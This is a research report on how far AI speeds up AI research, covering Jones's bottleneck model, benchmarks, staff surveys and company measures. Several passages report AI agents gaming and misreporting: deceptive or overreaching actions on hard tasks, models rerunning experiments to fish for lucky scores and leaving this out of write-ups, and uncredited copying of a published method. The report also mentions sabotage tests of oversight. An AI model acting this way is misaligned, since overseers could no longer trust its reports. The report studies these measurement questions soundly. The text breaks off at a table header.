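Even if AI overcomes the bottlenecks in some fields, Baumol's cost disease still holds back the economy. Jones calls these two constraints the "double bottleneck".

Suppose people spend half of their income on products whose productivity growth rises from 2% to 20% a year because research on them becomes ten times as fast. Productivity in the other half still grows by 2%. At first, the economy grows by about 11% a year, the average of the two rates. But if the elasticity of substitution between the two groups (σ) is 0.5, people spend less and less of their income on the first group as it gets cheaper. Growth falls to about 7% after ten years, 5% after twenty and less than 3% after forty, even though research on the first group never slows down.

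Computers are the clearest historical case. By Jones's figures, the number of calculations a dollar buys has risen by a factor of about 10¹⁷ over five decades, while economy-wide productivity has only tripled. A restaurant still works much as it did fifty years ago, and people now spend far more on meals out than on computers.

Some recent estimates for AI are similarly modest. Agrawal and colleagues cite Jones and Tonetti's model, in which gradual automation leaves output only 4% above its usual path after 20 years and 19% above it after 40. They also cite Charles Jones's calculation that automating all cognitive labour, about a third of the economy, would raise output by only 50% even if the machines were infinitely productive. This comes from dividing 1 by the remaining two thirds, as in Amdahl's law. With σ = 0.5, and with the freed workers and equipment moving to the remaining tasks,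 the gain would be 125%.

Daron Acemoglu's estimate is lower still, at no more than a 0.55% gain in productivity over ten years. It leaves out any effect of AI on science, because Acemoglu thought large advances of that kind were unlikely within the decade. Such advances have already happened in mathematics, but they have probably done very little for productivity so far because the results have no direct practical uses yet.

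There is one good reason to think the second bottleneck will be weaker for AI than it was for computers or farm machinery. Much of the slow part of the economy is services, and many services involve a lot of thinking. In the talk, Jones gives medical diagnosis, legal work and driving as examples of jobs that have been hard to improve and AI may be able to do much more cheaply.

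## Testing AI on individual research tasks

Two of the three unknowns in Jones's model, the automated share and the productivity of AI, are easier to measure than σ. Researchers can give people and AI the same tasks and compare how much each produces for its cost. The comparison needs to include the cost of failed attempts and of the time people spend identifying them, both of which test scores usually leave out.

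### From a test result to a model input

Jones's cost advantage, c_j, is the work a machine does per dollar divided by the work a person does per dollar. In a test, this equals the cost of one correct result from a person divided by the cost of one from the machine. Cunningham and colleagues apply the same standard to research as a whole, which they call automatable once AI alone can make improvements at least as good as those of human researchers at equal cost.

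Suppose a programmer takes ten hours to write a data analysis, at $100 an hour. An AI agent costs $30 per attempt and gets the analysis right half of the time. These numbers are hypothetical, but *AI's capability improvements haven't come from it getting less affordable* estimates that real models also cost roughly 3% as much as a person on tasks so long that the models succeed only half of the time. Someone also has to check each attempt.

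| Costs included | Cost of one correct analysis from AI | Cost advantage |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | $30 | 33 |
| Failed attempts as well | $60 | 17 |
| Failed attempts and 1 hour of checking per attempt | $260 | 3.8 |
| Failed attempts and 5 hours of checking per attempt | $1,060 | 0.94 |

In the third row, $200 of the $260 pays for human checking. Making the AI free would therefore raise the cost advantage only from 3.8 to 5, while increasing the success rate to 90% would raise it to 6.9. Toby Ord warns that the cost of running AI may grow faster than the length of the tasks it can do, which would make the most advanced systems less competitive with people over time. In this example, the price per attempt would have to rise more than 13-fold to make the programmer cheaper, whereas an increase in checking time from one hour to just under five would be enough.

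Automatic tests can replace some of the checking, but they miss many problems. METR found that software project maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written changes that pass the automatic tests in SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of programming problems. If half of the apparently correct analyses in the example were unusable, the cost advantage would fall from 3.8 to 1.9. Checkers also have to look for deception and overreach, as well as honest mistakes. According to METR's *June 2026 progress report*, agents faced with hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to finish them or appear to do so.

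The table assumes that a new attempt is as likely to succeed as the last one. If the AI always fails at the same analyses, trying again wastes money. The laboratory should let it try once and give the failures to the programmer. This costs $130 plus half of $1,000, or $630 per analysis, so the AI is worth only 1.6 times what it replaces.

The next step is to repeat the calculation for every task in a project. Suppose there are five equally important tasks, and AI has cost advantages of 12, 3.8, 1.5, 0.9 and 0.1. The laboratory uses AI for the first three, so the automated share a is 60%. With σ = 0.5, the average advantage C on those three is about 3.4, and research is 1.9 times as fast as with people alone. If quicker checking then raises the fourth task's advantage from 0.9 to 1.2, the automated share rises to 80%, but research is still only 2.0 times as fast as with people alone, because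 AI is only slightly better value than a person at that task.

For a real field, someone first has to list the tasks. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D*, named after the US government's database of occupations, lists more than sixty tasks in AI research and rates from 0 to 5 how far current AI automates each. The ratings are the researchers' judgement, so they are more useful for deciding what to test than for setting values of c_j.

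### Average scores and PaperBench

Most tests report the percentage of tasks that AI gets right. Jones points out that this is reasonable if the aim is a high exam mark, but not if one mistake makes a building collapse.

An average score doesn't show which steps an AI system fails, and this matters more to a laboratory than a few extra percentage points. Suppose two systems both score 90% on a project with ten steps. The first has a 90% chance of getting each step right, while the second always gets the first nine right and always fails the tenth. If a single failure ruins the project, the first system finishes it 35% of the time and the second never does. But a laboratory that knows about the tenth step can give it to a person, and then the second system's projects succeed every time. With the first system, people have to check every step.

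Jones's example is PaperBench, a 2025 test by Starace and colleagues in which AI had to replicate 20 machine learning papers. They divided the work into 8,316 individually gradable parts, and the best system at the time scored 21%. They also recorded how long people and AI took, so c_j can be estimated for each part. Jones proposes basing the automated share on the parts that AI does reliably and more cheaply than people.

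If the 21% were a fixed set of parts that AI could do at no cost, replication would be at most 1.6 times as fast under Jones's formula with σ = 0.5. But an average of 21% could also come from a system that gets each part right about a fifth of the time. The automated share would then depend almost entirely on the cost of checking and could be anywhere from 0 to 100%.

The 21% is now out of date. By April 2026, METR was reporting that agents could complete some programming tasks that would take a person weeks, such as rebuilding a 16,000-line program. Matching a paper's scientific results is still harder than writing the code. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) gave a leading model the full text of a paper about a new training technique, but the model couldn't match the paper's reported score.

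### Tests with a quick score

Calculating a cost advantage also requires the price of human work, which few tests record. METR estimated it for the NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition to train a small language model as fast as possible. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, METR interviewed two of the most active contributors and had an AI model estimate the effort behind each improvement. Both methods gave roughly 16 hours of work for every 1% gain in speed, or about $2,500 at $150 an hour. This price rightly includes the time spent on ideas that didn't work, which made up most of the contributors' hours.

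METR then let several AI models work alone on a version that people had already optimised heavily, with up to $10,000 per run. It defines the *expenditure horizon* as the budget at which AI and people achieve the same improvement. AI is the cheaper option below that budget, and people are cheaper above it. The estimates ranged from $0 to $3,300. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 were random noise, while GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 achieved real gains of about 1% and 1.5%.

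These results don't fit neatly into Jones's model, which gives AI a single cost advantage in each task. An agent with a horizon of $3,300 matches people at that budget, so c_j is 1. If it went on to spend $10,000 for a total gain of 1.5%, c_j would be less than 0.4, because people would have produced a 4% gain for the same money. A well-run laboratory would switch to people before the horizon, as soon as the next dollar spent on AI bought less progress than the next dollar spent on people.

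METR tested models that are now several generations old. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* compares 153 runs by 18 models on a related version of the competition. GPT-5.5 closed 8% of the gap to the human record and Opus 4.8 closed 39%. The newer Fable 5 closed 82% in a run of almost nine days. These results don't show the cost of each percentage point, but it would be surprising if the best expenditure horizon were still $3,300.

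In *RSI Arena* (2026), ten agents each had 1,000 hours of GPU time to turn one of NVIDIA's partly trained models into a useful assistant. The best agent, GPT-6 Astra, closed a median of 76% of the gap to NVIDIA's own finished version across 12 benchmarks, and the worst closed 32%. Agents beat NVIDIA's version on only 10 of 120 benchmark scores. The amount of GPU time an agent used was almost unrelated to its success. People preferred the model from an agent that used 19 GPU-hours to those from two agents that used about 1,000. Output per dollar can therefore differ 50-fold between agents with similar results, and a laboratory that picked the wrong agent would get a very misleading value of c_j.

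*TasteVal*, which tests how well AI chooses experiments, provides the strongest result for AI. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, at least two for each of eight problems in AI research, and paid them to read up on the subject first. They then compared each AI model with the best expert attempt at each problem. The best experts needed 2.3 times as much computing time as Opus 5.5 to reach the same score (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Opus 5.5 also cost about a thirtieth as much as an average expert.

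For this kind of work, c_j is therefore at least about 30. However, *TasteVal* covers only part of research taste. Jaffe and Sherburn chose the problems, selecting for fast feedback and easily verified results. The agents decided which experiment to run next, but not whether the problem was worth solving.

### Inventing a method

Owen and Bye, of Epoch AI, tested whether AI could invent a training method as good as one that people had recently published. The published method teaches a language model to learn from its own earlier mistakes. Owen and Bye chose two models that hadn't seen the paper, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, cut off their internet access and gave each 3,000 GPU-hours to improve on a strong existing method.

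GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, apparently by copying older techniques. Its method also slowed training, and adjusting for this lowers the figure to 15%. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models repeated almost identical training runs until one scored better by chance, and their reasoning showed that they knew this would inflate the results. Fable 5 described the repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". It mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out of its own.

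Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, had probably seen the paper during training. Astra scored highest by rebuilding part of the published method without acknowledging it, but neither model fully solved the task. Owen and Bye conclude that having ideas and carrying them out are both still bottlenecks.

This is decent evidence that these models couldn't do the paper's research, but it probably understates c_j because it compares them with a human project that succeeded, and many don't. If only one in five similar projects produced a method this good, the human cost per success would be five times the cost of the published project. AI could then succeed much less often than people and still be better value.

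### Open-ended questions

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested an AI agent on research that has no score to improve. They took the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but hadn't yet made public. They gave an agent running Opus 4.8 six days, $3,000 for running the AI and a separate budget for experiments to write its own paper on each question. The original authors then graded the agent's papers as conference reviewers would.

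They rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering without help and had proposed research directions much like the authors' own. But they tested their ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and presented the weak negative results as findings. They gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of the AI budget unspent. AI reviewers had pointed out many of the same problems over dozens of rounds of feedback, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol failed in nearly all the same ways.

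Two papers is a small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written them and might have preferred their own way of answering the question. Under blind review, however, a developer can submit many AI-written papers and report only the accepted ones, which leaves out the cost of failed attempts. That cost made a large difference in the data analysis example. Kirgis and colleagues also cite an experiment in which two NeurIPS committees reviewed the same papers. About half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the review had been rerun.

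The automated share implied by this result depends on how finely the model divides the work. If the task is to produce a publishable paper, AI produced none at any price, so c_j is zero and the share is zero. If engineering counts as a separate task, AI did all of it, and the share is perhaps a half. The finer division is more useful here, since a laboratory can give the engineering to AI and keep the other decisions for people.

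The most recent evidence comes from METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). METR added longer versions of its usual tasks and some tasks that depend on judgement. In one judgement task, AI models designed new tests of AI for METR's researchers to assess. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the researchers found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, although they continued to improve quickly on tasks that a computer can check. The weight that the test-design result deserves depends on how many tests the models designed and how often METR's own staff come up with useful ones.

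AI companies also assess research ability in the system cards or model cards that accompany new models, but mostly to decide whether a model has crossed a safety threshold. The forecasting company FutureSearch reports that Google DeepMind lists Gemini 4 Argon as not having reached the thresholds for automating and accelerating machine learning research. This result can't be used to estimate c_j, because AI could be far cheaper than people at many tasks without crossing either threshold. The documents can also omit relevant evidence. Kirgis and colleagues note that OpenAI advertised how GPT-5.6 Sol had helped to train a smaller model and saved its researchers several weeks, but left this out of the 81-page system card.

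### Does cheap checking explain the pattern?

AI seems to do well when a computer can quickly check the result and badly when the task requires choosing a direction. This may be because developers have improved AI at coding and mathematics largely through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers. Successful answers are much harder to reward when success is poorly defined or takes a long time to confirm. Cunningham and colleagues warn that AI could get better at optimising benchmarks for AI research without getting better at other valuable work.

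METR's update is stronger evidence for this explanation than a comparison between separate studies, because the same generation of models did well on one kind of task and badly on the other. Results from separate studies can easily differ just because one tested newer models. Kirgis and colleagues, for example, used Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, whereas the best result in *TasteVal* came from the later Opus 5.5. The surge in solved mathematics problems also fits this explanation, since a computer can check many of the proofs.

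Owen and Bye's test doesn't fit so well, because the agents had a numerical score to improve and still achieved little. One possible reason is that the score was so noisy that luck could look like progress, which made it hard to tell which ideas were working. Another is that their test required a single large improvement, while the speedrun rewards many small ones. This would agree with Cunningham and Shetty's picture, in which agents quickly make the easy discoveries but can't make the others.

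*TasteVal* is the opposite kind of exception. Choosing the next experiment is part of directing research, and the best AI model did it better than experts. How soon a decision can be judged right or wrong therefore seems to matter more than whether it involves directing research or carrying it out. An agent that chooses a bad experiment in *TasteVal* finds out within hours, while a laboratory that chooses a bad research question may not find out for years.

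Slow feedback reduces c_j in a second way, because people who use the AI also have to wait to learn whether its work is good, or pay an expert to judge it. Experts took days to review the papers in Kirgis and colleagues' experiment. Even if half of such papers were good, identifying them might use up much of what a laboratory had saved.

Some reports from AI companies suggest that AI already makes more of these decisions than the tests imply. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*, Anthropic said in June 2026 that people were responsible for only a single-digit percentage of directional decisions. In a count like this, choosing a minor setting has the same weight as choosing a research programme, so people could still be making most of the decisions that matter. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published in November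 2026, describes a division of labour much closer to the test results, in which AI agents run experiments and sometimes propose their own, while people set the priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

### Trials of people working with AI

Nearly all of these tests measure AI working alone. In practice, researchers use it for some parts of a task and do the rest themselves, which could be better value than either people or AI alone. METR expects this if people choose well when to use AI, but its best-known experiment had the opposite result.

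In that randomised trial, which METR published in July 2025, 16 experienced developers worked on 246 tasks in open-source software projects that they knew well. METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid the use of AI. The developers expected AI to reduce their working time by 24%, but they took 19% longer with it. Afterwards they still believed that it had made them about 20% faster. The tools were from early 2025, so the slowdown is weak evidence about the agents of late 2026. The developers' misjudgement is more relevant today, because much of the evidence from inside AI companies relies on what staff say about their own productivity.

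METR started a second study with newer tools, but announced in February 2026 that it was redesigning the experiment because wider use of AI had caused selection effects. Developers who rely on AI may refuse to join a study that sometimes forbids it, or may withhold tasks they don't want to do without it.

Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take ten hours without AI, and AI halves the time for five of them. The true saving is 25 hours out of 100. If the developer withholds four of those five tasks from the study, it covers only six tasks and measures a saving of 5 hours out of 60, or about 8%. Assigning the six tasks at random doesn't solve the problem, because most of the tasks where AI helps never entered the study. The bias also grows as AI improves, since more people then have tasks they would hate to do without it.

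Even a perfect trial would leave open which tasks to count, because people change what they do once they have AI. METR distinguishes between uplift on old tasks, uplift on new tasks and uplift in value. Suppose a researcher used to spend 10% of the week on charts, and AI makes charts 20 times as fast. The old week's work now takes 90.5% of a week, an uplift of 1.1. But because charts are now so quick to make, the researcher spends half of the week on them. The new week's work would have taken ten and a half weeks without AI, so the uplift on new tasks is 10.5. The uplift in value is probably somewhere in between, and much closer to 1.1 if most of the extra charts aren't very useful. A researcher who says in a survey that AI has made work ten times as fast could therefore be right, even if the research has barely sped up.

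## Measuring AI's contribution inside AI companies

AI companies can watch their own staff use AI on real research, including the open-ended work that is hard to test. They ask staff how much more they get done with AI, count lines of code, track how much computing power coding agents use and rate how far AI leads each kind of task. Most of these numbers have risen very quickly. But forecasters can't put them straight into a model, because AI can make one task many times faster while research as a whole gets only slightly faster.

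### Asking the staff

In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 people from its research teams. They estimated how much they produced with the company's Mythos Preview model, compared with what they would have produced without any AI, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic calls this plausible in *When AI builds itself* but expects the true gain was somewhat lower.

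METR (2026) got lower answers by asking about value. It surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, including 129 academics and doctoral students and 87 software engineers. It asked three questions about value, including how many months people would have needed, without AI, to deliver work as valuable as last month's, and how many copies of themselves, working without AI, their team would have to hire to replace them. The median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2, compared with 3 when METR asked about speed.

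Even the value figures may be too high. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and those who did may have unusual views about AI. METR looked closely at seven people who had given at least two value estimates of tenfold or more. Two had public work METR could inspect, and METR was confident that both had overstated the gain. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they remembered the trial in which developers thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

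Anthropic's earlier surveys were much smaller, and those for two of its models had fewer than 20 respondents each. METR (2026) reviewed the company's February 2026 risk report and concluded that the survey it cited provided little evidence about risk, partly because of its small size and the way the questions were framed. The March poll is large enough, but respondents still had to imagine doing their job without AI. METR recommends also asking managers or productivity researchers, since they are closer to decisions about whether AI is worth the money.

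Estimates of AI's contribution involve less guesswork when they use records of actual work. METR (2026) used transcripts of coding sessions by seven of its technical staff in January 2026 to estimate how much time they had saved with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The estimated time savings ranged from 1.5-fold to 13-fold. These figures are soft upper limits on the true gain because they cover only the tasks people chose to give to the agent.

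### From faster tasks to faster research

Suppose a researcher spends 20 hours of a 40-hour week coding, and AI makes coding four times as fast. The same work now takes 25 hours, so labour speeds up 1.6-fold, as in Amdahl's law. But the laboratory has no more chips for experiments than before. If labour is a third of research cost, roughly what Ho and Whitfill assume, and the elasticity of substitution (σ) between labour and experiments is 1, research effort rises by a factor of 1.6^(1/3), or about 1.17. The value of σ hardly matters for such a small change, since the factor is 1.14 if σ is 0.5 and 1.18 if σ is 2.

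The calculation so far assumes that nobody has to check the AI's code and that people use the time they save as productively as before. Suppose instead that checking takes five hours a week, which leaves ten hours saved, and that the researcher spends half of those ten on charts and small tools worth only a fifth as much per hour as the usual work.

| What the calculation includes | Labour uplift | Increase in research effort |
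|---|---|---|
| Coding four times as fast | 1.6 | 1.17 |
| Checking as well | 1.33 | 1.10 |
| Checking and the shift towards low-value tasks | 1.2 | 1.06 |

If AI speeds up making the charts and tools 20-fold, all the work in the new week would have taken about 3.7 weeks without AI. The researcher could therefore truthfully report working nearly four times as fast, even though the laboratory's research effort has risen by 6%.

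Anthropic describes a case in which Claude did work that would not have been done otherwise. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same. The fixes were probably worth less than four years of an engineer's time, which is presumably why the company had not already made them. Anthropic also says that human code review has become a bottleneck.

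Coding agents also need chips. If they take 10% of the computing power that used to go to experiments, the 1.17 in the first row falls to 1.09.

Some errors understate AI's contribution. If AI sped up all of the researcher's work fourfold, not just the coding, research effort would rise almost 1.6-fold. METR also points out that estimates for individual workers leave out research that AI does autonomously and any gains from reorganising the company around AI.

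### Code and computing power

Before Claude Code came out in February 2025, Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase. By May 2026 it wrote more than 80%. In September the figure passed 90%, according to an October securities filing described in Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026).

If AI writes 90% of the code, that doesn't mean programmers have become ten times as productive. A programmer could keep writing 1,000 lines a week while an agent adds 9,000 lines of low-value scripts. AI's share would be 90%, but useful output would hardly have changed. A post from Redwood Research makes this point and includes a guess that engineers would be less than twice as productive at a 90% share. The share also can't rise much further, so it will soon stop reflecting improvements in AI.

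The amount of code per person has no such limit. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, works out what this implies if the new code is as good as the old and people spent half of their time coding before AI. If AI makes an hour of coding g times as productive, and people divide their time in the best way, their labour uplift is

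U = [½·g^(σ−1) + ½]^(1/(σ−1))

and the amount of code rises by a factor of g^σ · U^(1−σ). Here σ measures how easily coding can replace the rest of a researcher's work. Setting the rise in code to 8 gives the following results:

| σ | Speed-up per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Labour uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114 | 3.5% | 2.6 |
| 0.5 | 23 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 | 50% | 2.8 |
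| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.9 |

The uplift barely changes from row to row. If σ is low, people respond to faster coding by moving to other work, so coding must have become extremely fast to produce eight times as much code in the little time they still spend on it. If σ is high, they spend most of their time coding, and a modest speed-up is enough. If σ were 0, the amount of code could at most double. Kwa thinks it unlikely that coding has become more than 23 times as fast or takes up less than 17% of people's time, and concludes that σ is at least 0.5.

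That would be useful evidence about bottlenecks if a line of code were still as valuable as it was in 2024. In METR's early trial, developers wrote about 1.8 times as many lines with AI, though the estimate is very uncertain. Kwa applies this ratio to Anthropic, allows for the fact that AI speeds up unimportant code the most, and gets an uplift of 1.8 to 2.1. Kwa's central estimate for coding agents alone is about 2.5, but some colleagues at METR disagree.

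Kwa points out that the stable result also depends on the number 8. The effect of σ nearly cancels when code rises by a factor of about 7.4 (e²), but not when it rises by much more. According to the securities filing, daily code per engineer was more than 45 times the 2024 level by the third quarter. For a 45-fold increase, the same formula gives an uplift of 3.7 if σ is 0.5, 6.7 if it is 1 and 12 if it is 2. The uplift of 3.7 also requires coding to have become about 550 times as fast. It is much more likely that the average line is now worth far less, so code volume is a poor guide to research effort from here on.

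Kwa also calculates how much labour uplift speeds up research, using a formula in which labour has an exponent of 0.55 and computing power 0.45. An uplift of 2.8 then speeds up research 1.8-fold. If labour's exponent were one third, the same uplift would speed up research only 1.4-fold.

People disagree widely about this exponent. When Anthropic released Mythos Preview in April 2026, it said that doubling overall progress would require roughly ten times the uplift it had observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* interprets this as an uplift of about 40-fold and argues that about 5-fold would be enough. It estimates that the equivalent figure in a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is around 8-fold. The table shows the exponent each figure implies if σ between labour and computing power is 1.

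| Source | Labour uplift needed to double progress | Implied exponent on labour |
|---|---|---|
| Kwa | 3.5 | 0.55 |
| Redwood Research | 5 | 0.43 |
| AI Futures Project's model | 8 | 0.33 |
| Anthropic | 40 | 0.19 |

Anthropic has not published how it measures the overall speed-up, so outsiders can't tell whether it really gives labour so little weight or meant something else by "uplift".

Spending on agents is harder to inflate with low-value work than lines of code are, because chips running agents can't run experiments at the same time. So the 100-fold rise in the share of OpenAI's research compute that goes to coding agents is a good sign that its researchers find them useful. The share itself, which OpenAI has not disclosed, would be much more informative. Combined with figures for the rest of the research budget, it would help to estimate the gain in progress from better agents, as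 spending shares do in Jones's model.

### Anthropic's task inventory

In September 2026 Anthropic published an estimate that covers much more than code. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, by Favaro and Wright, measures how much of the company's AI research and development AI leads:

1. Anthropic divides the work into 378 categories.
2. It weights each category by the staff time it takes up.
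3. Its own models rate how far AI has automated each category.
4. The weighted ratings give the share of the work that AI leads.

Suppose there were only three categories, which took up 50%, 30% and 20% of staff time. If Claude led only the smallest, the result would be 20%. For the real inventory, the result was 26% in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February.

This measure is closer to the automated share (a) in Jones's model than AI's share of code is, because it includes work such as choosing and interpreting experiments and gives more weight to activities that take more time. It isn't quite the same, since people still supervise the work that Claude leads. Even if supervision took no time, handing over 26% of the work would speed up labour only 1.35-fold with σ = 0, or 1.8-fold with σ = 0.5.

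Staff reported a fourfold gain in a poll taken only a month after the automated share was below 1%. If they were right, nearly all of the gain must have come from AI's help with tasks that people still led. An automated share therefore misses much of AI's contribution when people and AI work on the same task.

Carrying out most of a project is different from leading it, so the 26% may be consistent with *When AI builds itself*, which describes direction-setting as a single-digit percentage of the work and the rest as work that Claude could handle. Claude might write all the code and run every experiment while a person chooses the question, picks the approach and decides what the results mean.

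Anthropic has some evidence on whether Claude could take over more of these decisions. It found 129 moments in research sessions when a researcher was about to take an unhelpful detour, and had its models suggest a next step without seeing what happened. A separate Claude model, which judged the suggestions knowing how the session ended, rated Mythos Preview's above the researcher's choice 64% of the time. The figure for Anthropic's best model five months earlier was 51%. At another 127 moments, when the researcher's next move was strong, the judge rated the models' suggestions higher only about 20% of the time. Claude may therefore be useful for a second opinion well before it can direct a project by itself.

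The inventory's result can depend on whether tasks are weighted by the time they took before AI or the time they take now. Suppose coding used to take 20 hours of a 40-hour week, Claude now leads it, and people spend 5 hours supervising. Coding's weight is 50% based on the old week, but 20% based on the 25 hours that the same work now requires. With current weights, the AI-led share could stop rising only because people spend less time on the work that AI has taken over.

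Another weakness is that AI models rate their own contribution. If the ratings are always too high, the August level would be overstated, but the direction of change might still be right. If the rater or its instructions changed between February and August, that change could account for part of the rise. The public can't check the ratings against the work. Anthropic plans to give independent evaluators from several organisations access similar to that of its internal risk assessment teams, partly so that they can monitor figures like these.

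### The overall pace of progress

A company can avoid some of these conversions by measuring how quickly its models improve. Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that AI had not significantly sped up its progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (Decrypt, 2026) describes the company's internal index of AI capabilities, which had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute.

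The remaining 12% isn't comparable with Anthropic's 26%. Google DeepMind counted code changes, while Anthropic weighted its categories by staff time and included work other than code.

A steady index is also compatible with AI being quite useful. If an index normally rises by 14 points a year, a 1.17-fold speed-up adds only about 1.2 points in six months, which would be easy to miss with a handful of new models. Koray Kavukcuoglu, the laboratory's chief, said in an interview published on 29 November that recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build its successors, was a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). Perhaps AI's contribution grew after October, or Kavukcuoglu would call even a modest speed-up major. Without a newer figure for the index, the October report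 is the better evidence.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) followed eleven weeks of access to internal data and about fifteen interviews with staff. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR found that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The 95% confidence interval is 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data give values from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4.

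METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, or about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, so AI alone would have made progress 1.7 times as fast. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. But the figures mainly concern tasks with clear answers, where AI has improved most.

A 1.7-fold acceleration in capabilities requires an even larger one in algorithms, because capabilities also rise with the size of training runs. Suppose that half of the earlier improvement came from larger runs and has continued at the same pace. Progress from everything else must then have become 2.4 times as fast. With an exponent of 0.55 on labour and no duplication (λ = 1), that requires a labour uplift of about 5. With an exponent of one third, it requires about 14, far more than staff reported in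 the spring. If METR's estimate is roughly right, the exponent on labour is probably above one third, or AI is also making each experiment more informative. Alternatively, the benchmarks may exaggerate the improvement.

The public can't check much of this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic had described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly be above 2. From the private figures, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

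The difference between 1.97 and 2 is much smaller than the uncertainty, but Anthropic treats a doubling as a safety threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but says those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

### What companies could report

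*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes measures that companies, outside organisations and governments could track. Two of these measures correspond closely to quantities in the models.

The **capital share of research spending** is the machine cost share, s, in Jones's model. To separate AI labour from other machines, a company would also have to measure the computing power used for experiments separately from that used by the agents that help to run them. The share could rise because AI has taken over more tasks or because the company is running larger experiments, and only the first is automation.

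Data on how researchers spend their time could help estimate σ between coding and other work. By Kwa's calculation, σ would be about 1 if an eightfold rise in code of equal quality left coding at half of people's time, and about 0.5 if coding had fallen to 17%. A company could collect this data with a short time diary, without asking anyone to imagine working without AI.

Other measures concern whether people can still control research that AI does. Chan and colleagues suggest recording cases where AI subverts the research process, how many defects are found and how long finding them takes, with serious defects counted separately. They also suggest directing an AI system to sabotage experiments, to see whether the company's normal oversight catches the sabotage. These figures matter for productivity too, because if serious mistakes take months to surface, some of the progress a company measures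 today will turn out to be wrong.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) points out that Chan and colleagues don't set a level at which automation becomes excessive. Anthropic publishes some similar measures, also without values that would trigger limits on how it uses AI.

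## Projecting AI's share of research tasks

Tests and company data describe AI at one moment, but a forecast requires an estimate of how quickly the automated share, a, will rise. Anthropic's figures for February and August 2026 are almost the only direct record of how this share changes, and they cover one company for six months. Forecasters therefore extrapolate from other measurements, such as the length of the tasks AI completes or the speed-up that staff report, or they ask experts how fast research will progress.

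### From time horizons to an automated share

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), a METR study, introduced the *time horizon*. METR timed skilled people on a set of tasks, gave AI models the same tasks, and worked out the task length, in human time, at which each model succeeded half of the time. A model with a four-hour horizon has a 50% chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person four hours.

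Tadepalli converts horizons into an automated share with four assumptions:

1. The time a human expert needs for a task measures how difficult it is.
2. AI can do every task shorter than its horizon and no task longer than that.
3. Each task counts in proportion to its length, so a ten-hour task counts ten times as much as a one-hour task.
4. Above some length h₀, the share of work in longer tasks follows a power law.

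The share of work left to people is then

1 − a = (1 − a₀) · (h/h₀)^(−k)

where h is the horizon, a₀ is the automated share when the horizon is h₀, and k describes how quickly long tasks become rare. Each doubling of the horizon multiplies the human share by 2^(−k). Tadepalli's main estimate of k is 1.31, so each doubling automates about 60% of the remaining human work. At the bottom of the range, where k is 0.52, it automates only 30%.

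Among the METR tasks that Tadepalli uses, tasks longer than four hours account for 74% of the working hours. The table shows what would happen if research as a whole had the same mix. The maximum speed-ups assume unlimited AI labour and σ = 0.5.

| Time horizon | Human share, k = 1.31 | Maximum speed-up | Human share, k = 0.52 | Maximum speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
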